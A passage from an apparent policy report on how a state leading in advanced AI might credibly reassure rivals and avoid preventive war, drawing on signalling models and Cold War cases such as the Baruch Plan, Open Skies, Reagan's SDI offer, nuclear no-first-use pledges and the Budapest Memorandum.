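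Separation becomes possible if an aggressive leader also expects a loss, r, from leaving its lead unused. It might worry that the rival would catch up and that a more dangerous contest would follow. It will refuse to promise only if war now, which gives it −c, is no worse than promising and then cheating, which gives it V − m, and no worse than keeping its word, which gives it −r. This requires m to be at least V + c and r to be at least c. With r = 5, the aggressive leader finds an unused lead worse than war, so separation is possible, but only if the penalty m is at least 14.

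This outcome is more informative but less peaceful. An aggressive leader refuses to promise, so the rival learns which type it faces and attacks. For a government that mainly wants to avoid war, a penalty that binds both types is better than one that exposes the aggressive type. If r were only 3, an aggressive leader would make the promise, and a penalty of 13 would be enough to make it hold back.

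Patell and Guest doubt that public disgrace, the usual candidate for a penalty of this size, would be enough. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments punish a state's bad behaviour through their later dealings with it, and a state that dominated them could ignore that. It would still suffer some penalty, because by ruling through fear it would lose the goodwill it could have enjoyed by getting rich peacefully.

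Congress could make using force politically harder at home. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult it before any use of force against a foreign state, so that members would have a chance to object. The requirement would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might be over in hours and involve no human soldiers. The president can also delay telling the intelligence committees about a covert operation as long as he informs them "in a timely fashion", and Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline.

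A deposit does not depend on voters or foreign opinion, because the leader loses something material if it breaks its word. The deposit still has to be worth at least V. In Patell and Guest's payoffs, the leader also loses it if the rival attacks anyway, which would make a real government reluctant to hand one over. They discuss escrow accounts and automatic penalties as ways to build such losses into a promise. They also discuss weapons designed so that they cannot strike first, which would remove an option from the leader rather than penalizing its use.

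### When the rival is unsure

All this assumes that the leader is certain to get a decisive advantage. If it isn't, the same payoffs make the condition for the rival to wait much easier to meet. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will eventually dominate it, and L its loss if that happens. The rival expects to lose pL by waiting and c by fighting, so even without a signal it does better to wait if p is less than c/L. If it would lose 20 from domination and 4 from war, it waits whenever p is below 20%.

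The 56% threshold in the previous section's worked example follows the same rule. The 20% threshold here is lower because domination is five times as bad as war.

Suppose Beijing saw a 50% chance of each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one if so, and that Washington would then use it to destroy its rivals. Then p would be 12.5%, and Beijing would wait. If it instead put the first two at 60% each and the third at 80%, p would be about 29%, and it would attack. A pledge that lowered the third estimate from 80% to 50% would reduce p to 18% and prevent the war, even though Beijing would still be quite suspicious.

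The game also assumes that a preventive attack always succeeds. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the leader, the rival would have half as much to gain by fighting, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 40%. Hardened and dispersed data centres would therefore reduce the reassurance the leader had to provide, unless the rival saw them as preparations for domination and raised its estimate of p.

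### Growing power and changing governments

Patell and Guest identify two problems that weaken any signal over time. In one, which they call the power-shift problem, the penalty must be large enough to deter the leader once it has a decisive advantage, but by then the gains from domination may have grown and the penalty may hurt the leader much less. A penalty of 12 is enough when the value of domination, V, is 10, but if AI raised V to 30, the leader would choose domination and accept the penalty.

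The type-shift problem is that a restrained government can become aggressive. Elections bring in new people, and those already in office may change their minds once domination looks achievable. Nobody in government has had that much power before, so a record of caution is weak evidence of how an official would use it. Patell and Guest model this by giving a restrained leading state some chance of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the state would dominate its rival after turning aggressive, the rival waits only when that chance is at most c/L, which is again 20% in the example. At 5% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 20% in the fifth year.

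Patell and Guest conclude that this drift can undo even the agreement in which both types promise restraint. Their payoffs don't quite support that, because a leader that turns aggressive still gains nothing by breaking its promise if the penalty is at least V. Drift matters when the penalty is too small to deter the leader after it turns aggressive, or when the rival was relying on what the promise revealed about the leader before the drift.

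In the separating case, the penalty is 14 and only a restrained leader makes the promise. But if that leader later turned aggressive, it would break the promise, because it would lose 4 by dominating its rival and 5 by leaving its lead unused. A penalty of 15 would be enough to stop it. Evidence about a government's present motives can go out of date at the next election. Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy partly for this reason, but diplomacy can only update the evidence. A large enough penalty works whoever is in office, though the power-shift problem may still make the penalty too small.

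### How much depends on the assumed payoffs

Sunk and instalment costs fail whatever the exact numbers, as long as both types suffer equally from war. Suppose instead that domination were worth only 2, and war would cost a restrained leader 4 but an aggressive one 1. The restrained leader would pay up to 4 to avoid war and the aggressive one only up to 3, so a payment of 3.5 would tell them apart. This could happen if aggressive governments cared much less about casualties. Such a difference doesn't help much when the advantage is truly decisive, because it would have to be greater than V.

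Patell and Guest also hold V, the value of domination, fixed, but some measures would reduce it. Giving a rival chips or models might cut V from 10 to 6, and the penalty needed to restrain an aggressive leader would fall by the same amount. They set aside measures that preserve a balance of power because they study what a leader does once it has an advantage. Montgomery's warning also applies to these measures, because the leader would be strengthening a state that might be hostile.

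The rival's nuclear weapons have a similar effect. If an attempt at domination carried a 10% chance of retaliation that would reduce the leader's payoff by 60, its expected gain would fall from 10 to 4. The leader would then need to arrange a penalty of only 4, because the risk of retaliation would supply the other 6. If Fearon is right that AGI will not free anyone from nuclear retaliation, V may be small or negative, and Patell and Guest's hardest case would not arise.

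The results differ from Kydd's mostly because of what a hostile state gives up by pretending to be benign. In Kydd's game, it passes up a chance to exploit the other side immediately. In Patell and Guest's game, the leader has nothing to exploit until the very end, so it gives up only what it puts into the signal. Kydd's model is no more hopeful under those conditions. At 20% trust, the first meeting had to be worth at least 40% of the second for reassurance to work. If a decisive advantage were worth a hundred times anything available earlier, an aggressive leader would have good reason to behave well until then.

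Yoder and Haynes cite their own later models, in which reassurance remains possible while power is shifting. With AI, the prospects for reassurance depend heavily on how quickly the lead grows. If the United States spent several years with a moderate advantage, it would have opportunities to coerce China, perhaps with cyberweapons that China could not yet stop. An aggressive government would be tempted to take those opportunities, particularly if it wasn't sure that a bigger advantage would ever arrive, so declining them would be meaningful evidence of restraint. If the lead went from negligible to decisive in a few months, China would have almost no such evidence.

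## Historical cases: offers to share or limit a decisive technology

Governments faced a version of this problem during the Cold War. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and in the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the Americans would build a shield against their missiles. Several times, one superpower offered to share, limit or open up the technology the other feared. The other usually refused, and the archives now show a good deal about why.

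### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to study how the world could control the new technology. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, what the United States should propose. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it as the most detailed American proposal of the period.

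The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not stop a determined government from making bombs in secret. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and to run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could keep their own power stations under licence. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. They hoped this would let a suspicious government join without having to believe the scheme would last. The weak point was the transition, because the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and the report set no date for the country to stop making them.

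President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch's speech of 14 June, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), made the terms harsher. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working and punishments for violators had been agreed. At that point, the Authority would also have full information on how to produce atomic energy. No great power could use its veto to escape punishment.

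Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". He was explaining why the United States needed guarantees, but the argument applied equally to the Soviet Union, which would have had to abandon its unfinished bomb programme.

The Soviet Union would also have had to act early, by letting the Authority survey its uranium and thorium. American bomber crews might have used the survey to find targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ore. Washington wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to continue, while keeping its own bombs, factories and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped partway, having given up very little.

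Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a plan that reversed the order. As the N.Z. Press Association reported at the time in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months and pass its own laws against violations within six. The plan kept the veto. Committees would work on preventing misuse, but the United States would have disarmed before anyone had inspected a Soviet plant. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the offer disingenuous and said that it obscured the basic issue of inspection. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that Gromyko argued in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

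Baruch chose to fight mainly over the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided, so abolishing the veto would have gained the United States almost nothing. By then Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

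On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote was not decisive because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, treats the plan as having failed by early 1947.

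The Soviet archives suggest that better terms would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, from the autumn of 1946. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov asked Stalin for permission to call for international inspection, and Stalin agreed two days later. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and Holloway thinks he wanted a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan mainly to deny the United States any political advantage from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

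Gromyko was probably right about Truman too. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of a deal and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. They also doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both governments, because one thorough enough for Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence. The order of the steps therefore does not fully explain the failure, but it gave each government an easy public reason to refuse a deal it did not want anyway.

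The talk of preventive war in these years came from the United States, the country that was ahead. Several American generals wanted to strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The United States was far stronger in 1946, but its atomic advantage could only shrink. The talk of preventive war is therefore consistent with Fearon's model, in which the state that expects to lose power has the motive to attack.

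### Atoms for Peace, 1953

President Eisenhower made a much smaller offer in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers each give some uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have had to disarm first or admit inspectors to its weapons plants.

The offer also required little sacrifice from the United States. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still come out relatively stronger. Molotov told the American Secretary of State in 1954 that the plan could spread the ingredients of bombs around the world, since a reactor that generates power also produces plutonium.

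The first Soviet response to Eisenhower's proposal was "violent and abusive", according to *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an article from the time in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the proposal was so popular in other countries that the Soviets eventually felt obliged to join, which took nearly three years. According to an American statement in the online archive of ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, 81 nations took part in approving the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency opened in 1957 but never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. It promoted civilian nuclear technology and later inspected it. The United States also trained foreign scientists and helped to supply research reactors to dozens of countries.

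Some of this help contributed to weapons programs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States, after promising to use both peacefully. The link is weaker for Israel and Pakistan. Israel received a small American research reactor and training, but made its weapons plutonium in another reactor built with French help. Pakistani scientists also trained in the United States, but Pakistan's first bombs relied on enrichment technology that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

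Atoms for Peace was a partial success because it created a lasting institution that both superpowers supported, but it did almost nothing to reduce their fear of each other. Their combined arsenals grew from more than 100 nuclear bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Washington and Moscow could cooperate on reactors for other countries because neither had to give up anything that protected it. A leading AI state that shared medical discoveries would be making the same kind of offer.

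### Open Skies, 1955

Eisenhower's next proposal did address the fear of attack. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he offered to exchange complete blueprints of each country's military establishments and to let each side photograph the other from the air (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). Both sides would begin at once, so neither had to go first. Cuts in weapons would wait until the two countries had tested a reliable inspection system. Eisenhower admitted that nobody yet knew how to verify the elimination of nuclear weapons.

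The terms were equal on paper, but the Soviet Union had much more to lose. A foreign government could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while Soviet forces relied on secrecy as one of their main protections. At the buffet that evening, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave Eisenhower an answer that the American note-taker called "100 percent negative" in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only help intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had.

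A week later Eisenhower gave his advisers a fuller account, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and mostly propaganda, and had asked him to accept a Soviet inspection plan from that May instead. The Soviet plan would have put observers at ports, railway junctions and similar places, where they might notice an army gathering. Eisenhower said he would accept it if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev did not reply. According to an American chronology, also held by ICAAD, the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 in December to urge negotiators to give priority to both ideas, but in February 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, again turned down aerial inspection.

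Khrushchev had some reason to suspect that the Open Skies offer was propaganda. In Geneva, Eisenhower said he had been searching for a way to convince everyone of American sincerity. But according to History.com's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, he later said he had known the Soviets would refuse. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the American purpose at the time as putting "maximum moral pressure on the Russians". An offer can be both sincere and designed to embarrass whoever rejects it, and the Soviets could not easily tell how far each was true of this one.

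The refusal was no more informative to Washington. A Soviet government would have wanted to keep foreign cameras out whether it was planning a surprise attack or hiding weakness. American intelligence was then greatly overestimating the future Soviet bomber force, and aerial photographs would have exposed the error. In 1956 the United States began taking such photographs anyway from U-2 spy planes. In 1960 the Soviets shot one down, and the resulting dispute led to the cancellation of a summit where, according to the Office of the Historian, the two sides were to discuss arms control. The flights gave Washington much of the information it had asked for in Geneva, but without the Soviet consent that might have made them reassuring. A treaty allowing agreed flights was not signed until 1992.

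### Reagan's offer to share missile defence, 1985 and 1986

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, perhaps with weapons in space. He saw it as a humane replacement for deterrence by threat of mutual destruction. To Soviet leaders it looked like preparation for a first strike, because even an imperfect shield might stop the few missiles that survived an American attack, leaving the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Their fear is the closest Cold War parallel to the fear that AI will give one country a decisive strategic advantage.

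Reagan responded by promising to share the missile-defence technology. He made the offer in person at Geneva in November 1985, but the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. In a letter in July 1986, Reagan proposed that both countries limit themselves to research and permitted testing for five years. After that, a country that wanted to deploy defences would have to propose a plan for sharing their benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either side could deploy anyway. The proposal therefore required only negotiations about sharing.

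Reagan and Gorbachev met again at Reykjavik in October 1986. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) records the last American proposal. For ten years neither country would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, but both could continue the research, development and testing it allowed. They would also eliminate all their ballistic missiles in that time, as Reagan told Americans the next day. Each country could then deploy defences. Gorbachev accepted very deep cuts but insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for all ten years. He feared that tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there, according to Making the History of 1989, an online archive, while Reagan believed that Congress would not fund a programme confined to the laboratory. The talks broke down over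 the laboratory restriction.

Gorbachev bluntly dismissed Reagan's promise to share SDI. "I don't believe you're going to share it," he told Reagan, according to a newspaper account quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*. "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us." According to official notes of the talks, he also said that Washington would not share machine tools or dairy equipment, and that sharing SDI would amount to a second American revolution.

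This was a good argument. The United States had chosen for years to restrict sales to the Soviet Union of many useful things that mattered far less than a missile shield. Those decisions were better evidence than Reagan's word of what a future administration would do. A leading AI state that promised to share the benefits of advanced AI while restricting exports of the chips that run it would invite the same reply.

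The timing also made the offer less credible. The United States would share the shield only after the missile cuts, when the Soviet Union would no longer have the ballistic missiles it might have used to punish a broken promise. The United States would have given up its ballistic missiles too, but it was much further ahead in the technology that would matter next. Reagan was also due to leave office in January 1989, years before there would be anything to share, so a future president and Congress would have had to keep his promise.

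Reagan seems to have been sincere in offering to share SDI. After the summit, in *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*, he described it as a guarantee against cheating that would spare both sides from watching each other suspiciously. Gorbachev told reporters that Washington was using it to gain military superiority (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The disagreement shows how little Reagan's sincerity did to reassure Moscow. Even a Soviet leader who believed him completely would have had to trust his successors, and neither side could know who they would be.

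### Gorbachev's reassurance of the West, 1985 to 1989

Gorbachev's early offers also met with doubt. In 1985 he paused Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined. In January 1986 he proposed that the world eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. An American official recalled in an oral history for the US Army Corps of Engineers that this looked like an attempt to win over world opinion. Reagan decided to answer with a detailed proposal of his own, partly to find out whether the Soviets were serious.

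After Reykjavik, Gorbachev stopped making his concessions depend on SDI. Early in 1987 he agreed to treat intermediate-range missiles separately, and that December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile sites at short notice, and some lived for years outside a missile factory. Soviet governments had resisted such intrusive inspections since 1946.

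Gorbachev went further on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without waiting for a treaty. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Soviet forces in those countries would shrink by 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks, and total cuts in Europe would be 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. The units leaving included assault and river-crossing troops, which an army needs mainly if it plans to advance. These cuts would have hurt a government preparing to invade Western Europe much more than one that only wanted to defend itself, so they are the kind of gesture that Kydd's model predicts will build trust.

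Western leaders came to believe Gorbachev at different times. Margaret Thatcher said in December 1984, before he took power, that she could do business with him, which was a judgement about the man more than about Soviet intentions. In May 1988, a reporter in Red Square asked Reagan whether he still thought of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire", and Reagan replied that he had been talking about another time (Hunt and Reynolds, *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*). By then Reagan had signed the missile treaty, and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan.

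Others remained sceptical for longer. In January 1989, six weeks after the UN speech, the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. President Bush spent months reviewing policy before he engaged seriously with Gorbachev. Many of the remaining doubts faded only when Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall that autumn. Reassuring the West had taken more than four years, and the most sceptical officials changed their minds only after the Soviet Union had lost much of what made it a threat.

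That leaves two explanations for the success, and they are hard to separate. Western leaders may have learned that Gorbachev's aims were peaceful, or they may simply have relaxed because his country was getting weaker. Gorbachev knew it was in decline, and notes of Politburo meetings before Reykjavik show him warning colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race. By cutting forces that the country could barely afford, he gave up less than a rising power would have. A leading AI state would be trying to reassure its rivals while its own strength was growing, and nothing Gorbachev did shows how to do that.

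### How the offers compare

| Offer | Order of steps | Could the offering state back out? | How the rival could check | Cost to the offering state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Soviet disclosure and international control, then American disarmament | Yes, until the last stages | International ownership and inspection | Large, but only at the end |
| Atoms for Peace | Both contribute material | Yes, by ending supplies | The new agency's accounts | Small |
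| Open Skies | Both act at once | Yes, but the other side would keep its photographs | Its own aircraft | Small for the United States, large for the Soviet Union |
| Sharing missile defence | Missile cuts, then sharing | Yes, until it handed the technology over | Nothing to check for years | Large, but falling on later governments |
| Gorbachev's treaty and cuts | Joint cuts under the treaty, then Soviet cuts alone | Only slowly and at great expense | Resident inspectors and satellites | Large and immediate |

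The most visible difference in Gorbachev's case is that he gave up things the West feared while he was still in office, and his successors would have needed years to rebuild them. Verification alone does not explain the pattern, since the Baruch Plan had more of it than any other offer. Simultaneous action does not explain it either, or Open Skies would have had a better chance. Under the American offers of 1946 and 1986, the United States, which led in the technology, would have made its sacrifice last. A leading AI state would repeat Baruch's mistake if it asked a rival to open its data centres now in return for restraint later.

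Who receives an offer also matters. Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans proposed, and he might have refused even an offer as generous as Gorbachev's. Reagan and Bush had to give up far less to accept. The five cases all come from one rivalry, and they are too few to separate the effect of an offer's terms from the effect of who was considering it.

The cases are also weak evidence about preventive attack, because the Soviet Union never came close to attacking in response to an offer it disbelieved. It tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the vote on the Baruch Plan. Stalin had good reasons to wait. He expected to catch up, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that he thought his large conventional forces could compensate until then. He also could not have destroyed the American programme. A state that is behind in AI might be able to sabotage the leader's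 data centres, and it would have less reason to wait if it thought the lead would be permanent.

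## The record of nuclear no-first-use pledges and security assurances

Nuclear-armed states have been promising restraint since 1964, and their promises are the closest existing model for a pledge not to exploit a lead in AI. Under a no-first-use pledge, a state promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, whoever the enemy is. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, while a positive security assurance is a promise to help the victim of a nuclear attack.

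### No-first-use pledges

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, it promised that it would never "at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first. According to a book extract in ThePrint, Premier Zhou Enlai supervised the drafting, and Mao Zedong and other leaders were then asked to approve the text. China also made an argument in the statement that a state behind in AI could make today. It asked why countries without nuclear weapons should believe that countries with huge arsenals wanted peace if those countries would not even promise not to use them.

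China's no-first-use pledge barely constrained China when it was made. China had tested one device, while the United States had thousands of warheads, so starting a nuclear war would have been suicidal. Almost any government in that position would have held back, so the pledge was weak evidence of China's intentions. The pledge restricts China more now that its arsenal is much larger.

The Soviet Union made the same promise at the United Nations in June 1982, with immediate effect. Export Law Blog's *Security Assurances* reproduces the text. NATO would not match the pledge because it relied on the threat of nuclear first use to offset the larger Soviet armies. Those armies gave Moscow less need to use nuclear weapons first, so the pledge was convenient for it. Russia dropped the pledge in its military doctrine of November 1993, when its conventional forces were in decline. An AI leader would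 be getting stronger rather than weaker, but any government whose power has changed has reason to ask whether an old promise still suits it.

India's 2003 doctrine pledges no first use and reserves nuclear weapons for retaliation against a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. But it explicitly keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack, so India could still be the first to use a nuclear weapon. In 2019 India's defence minister said that future policy would depend on circumstances.

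### Assurances to states without nuclear weapons

In the 1960s, governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. Many of them wanted the treaty to include a firm promise that nuclear states would not attack them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain refused and took the matter to the Security Council instead, according to the UN Secretariat's *Developments with regard to effective international arrangements to assure non-nuclear-weapon States* (1995). In 1968, the Council offered only a positive assurance, meaning a promise of help if a non-nuclear state were attacked with nuclear weapons.

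Negative assurances came later, in separate national statements, and only China's was unconditional. In 1978 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, or states with a comparable commitment. It made an exception for any state that joined a nuclear power in attacking the United States or its allies, which left Washington free to strike Poland or East Germany in a European war. The Soviet assurance, also from 1978, excluded any country with nuclear weapons on its soil, such as West Germany. Each superpower's promise therefore mainly covered countries it was unlikely to fight.

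The non-nuclear states had some bargaining power in 1995 because the United States wanted the NPT extended indefinitely, and a conference opening on 17 April would decide whether to extend it. All five recognised nuclear powers issued new statements on 5 and 6 April, and the American one kept the old exception. France told the United Nations that its negative assurance and those of the United States, Russia and Britain were now "practically identical".

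On 11 April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 984, *Security assurances* (1995). The resolution "takes note with appreciation" of the statements by the five nuclear powers but does not make them binding. The Council also expects its permanent members to act if someone attacks a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. Those members are the same five powers, and each has a veto, so an attacker among them could block any help. The following month, the treaty conference extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Non-nuclear states had accepted a permanent legal duty in return for political statements that the nuclear powers could revise.

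The Obama administration revised the American statement in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. It removed the exception for allies of nuclear powers and promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear NPT member that was complying with its non-proliferation obligations. Washington did not consider Iran compliant, so the promise did not cover it. The administration also reserved the right to change the promise if biological weapons became dangerous enough. The new assurance was broader and simpler, but the United States would still decide for itself who was complying.

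### What governments did behind their pledges

Outsiders seldom see the war plans behind a pledge, but after 1990 the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies began to open. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* describes a Soviet-drafted plan from 1964 that researchers found in Prague. The planners assumed that NATO would strike first. Soviet-led forces would then reach the Lyon area within nine days, with both sides using nuclear weapons routinely. The National Security Archive (2005) published other files containing plans to use nuclear weapons first, "ostensibly to preempt" the West.

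War planning from before 1982 does not prove that the Soviet no-first-use pledge of that year was false. East German army records are more relevant, and some 25,000 of them on Warsaw Pact war planning survived, according to the Wilson Center. They show that Pact forces kept practising an offensive with simulated nuclear strikes until 1990. These exercises don't prove the pledge was false either, since they could have assumed that the enemy fired first, but they gave NATO little reassurance.

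American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt a large NATO nuclear strike or to avoid general defeat. Pre-emption is a serious weakness in any no-first-use pledge, because a general who is sure that enemy missiles are about to launch may think of his own strike as a response.

For decades, China's nuclear forces were fairly consistent with its no-first-use pledge. It kept a small arsenal, with warheads stored apart from missiles, that could retaliate but could not disarm a superpower. A 1996 text on strategy for its missile force mentions no-first-use eighteen times, according to the extract in ThePrint. The text is better evidence than a speech at the United Nations because its readers were the officers who would have to fight. A commentator in The Japan Times (2024) reports hearing the pledge in every discussion with Chinese counterparts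 over more than twenty years, though a state can easily repeat a promise it does not intend to keep.

Many American officials doubt China's no-first-use pledge. Nobody can verify it, and China has recently built hundreds of missile silos. In 2024 the US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. It also thought that China was moving towards launching on warning, which means firing once sensors detect incoming missiles. Such a launch would break the pledge only if the warning were false. Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, added to the doubts by saying that Beijing should review its policy, although the government then reaffirmed it, the South China Morning Post reported.

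China is no more trusting of American assurances. The United States has never promised no first use against China, and it says its homeland missile defences are meant for smaller threats such as North Korea. Chinese planners fear those defences for the same reason Soviet leaders feared Reagan's SDI. Each government judges the other by what its forces could do and discounts what it says. China would probably treat an American AI pledge the same way, judging it against whatever it knew of American systems.

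### The Budapest Memorandum

The breakup of the Soviet Union left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up, and on 5 December 1994 it signed a memorandum in Budapest with the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The signatories had promised less than people often suppose, though many now cite Budapest as proof that security promises are worthless.

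In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to respect Ukraine's existing borders, not to attack it, and not to use economic coercion to control its decisions. They also repeated their negative nuclear assurance and promised to go to the Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if anyone questioned whether the commitments were being kept. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Timbie, an American participant, explained at the Belfer Center that the text merely "reaffirms" older commitments because the United States would not accept a new legal obligation.

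American officials went a little further in conversation. According to CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, a Stanford University commentary, they told Ukrainians that the United States would act if Russia broke its word but would not send troops, and they did not discuss what action it would take.

Ukraine's parliament insisted on binding guarantees. The Ukrainian text of the Budapest Memorandum used the word "guarantees" and had the same legal standing as the English text, which used "assurances". American diplomats chose that word because "guarantee" implied a commitment to fight. *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28* (Soldatenko, 2023) argues that the negotiators probably created this difference on purpose, since parliament would probably have rejected the weaker word. Serhii Kyslytsya, a senior Ukrainian official, calls the difference a mistranslation in NV's *Budapest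 Memorandum was mistranslated into Ukrainian, Kyslytsya said*.

Russia broke a clear promise not to attack Ukraine. The United States and Britain had never promised to fight, so they did not break their word by staying out. The United States gave well over $100 billion in aid over three years, which CISAC considers consistent with what officials said in 1993 and 1994. Russia's breach matters most for AI because a leading state would also be promising not to use its own strength against a weaker country, and Russia found the penalties for breaking that promise bearable.

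Ukraine's signature is also poor evidence that its leaders believed the promise. CISAC suggests that neither side foresaw what Russia would do, but a later article in Lawfare disputes this. In any case, Ukraine had few good alternatives, because it could not afford to maintain the weapons and faced isolation if it kept them. In return for giving them up, it got reactor fuel, debt relief and American money for dismantling the missiles. A government may accept a weak assurance because refusing would leave it worse off. A state that is behind in AI and accepted a pledge for that reason might keep preparing to attack.

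The memorandum had some use. A former Ukrainian diplomat said that invoking its consultation clause during the 2003 dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island led to talks that helped settle the crisis. Kyiv has since raised its demands. Kyslytsya wants the US Congress to ratify any new agreement and the English and Ukrainian versions to contain the same word, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian and English versions of security guarantees document*.

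### Libya, 2003 to 2011

In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It was still far from having a nuclear bomb. It expected better relations and an end to sanctions in return, and largely got both. The United States signed no treaty promising to leave Muammar Gaddafi's government alone, but a government that disarms and sees its isolation end may reasonably think its survival is part of the bargain.

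In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebel cities, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels win, and the rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The intervening governments could say they had broken no disarmament agreement, because they were responding to a civil war nobody had foreseen in 2003. But while the bombing was still going on, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament an invasion tactic.

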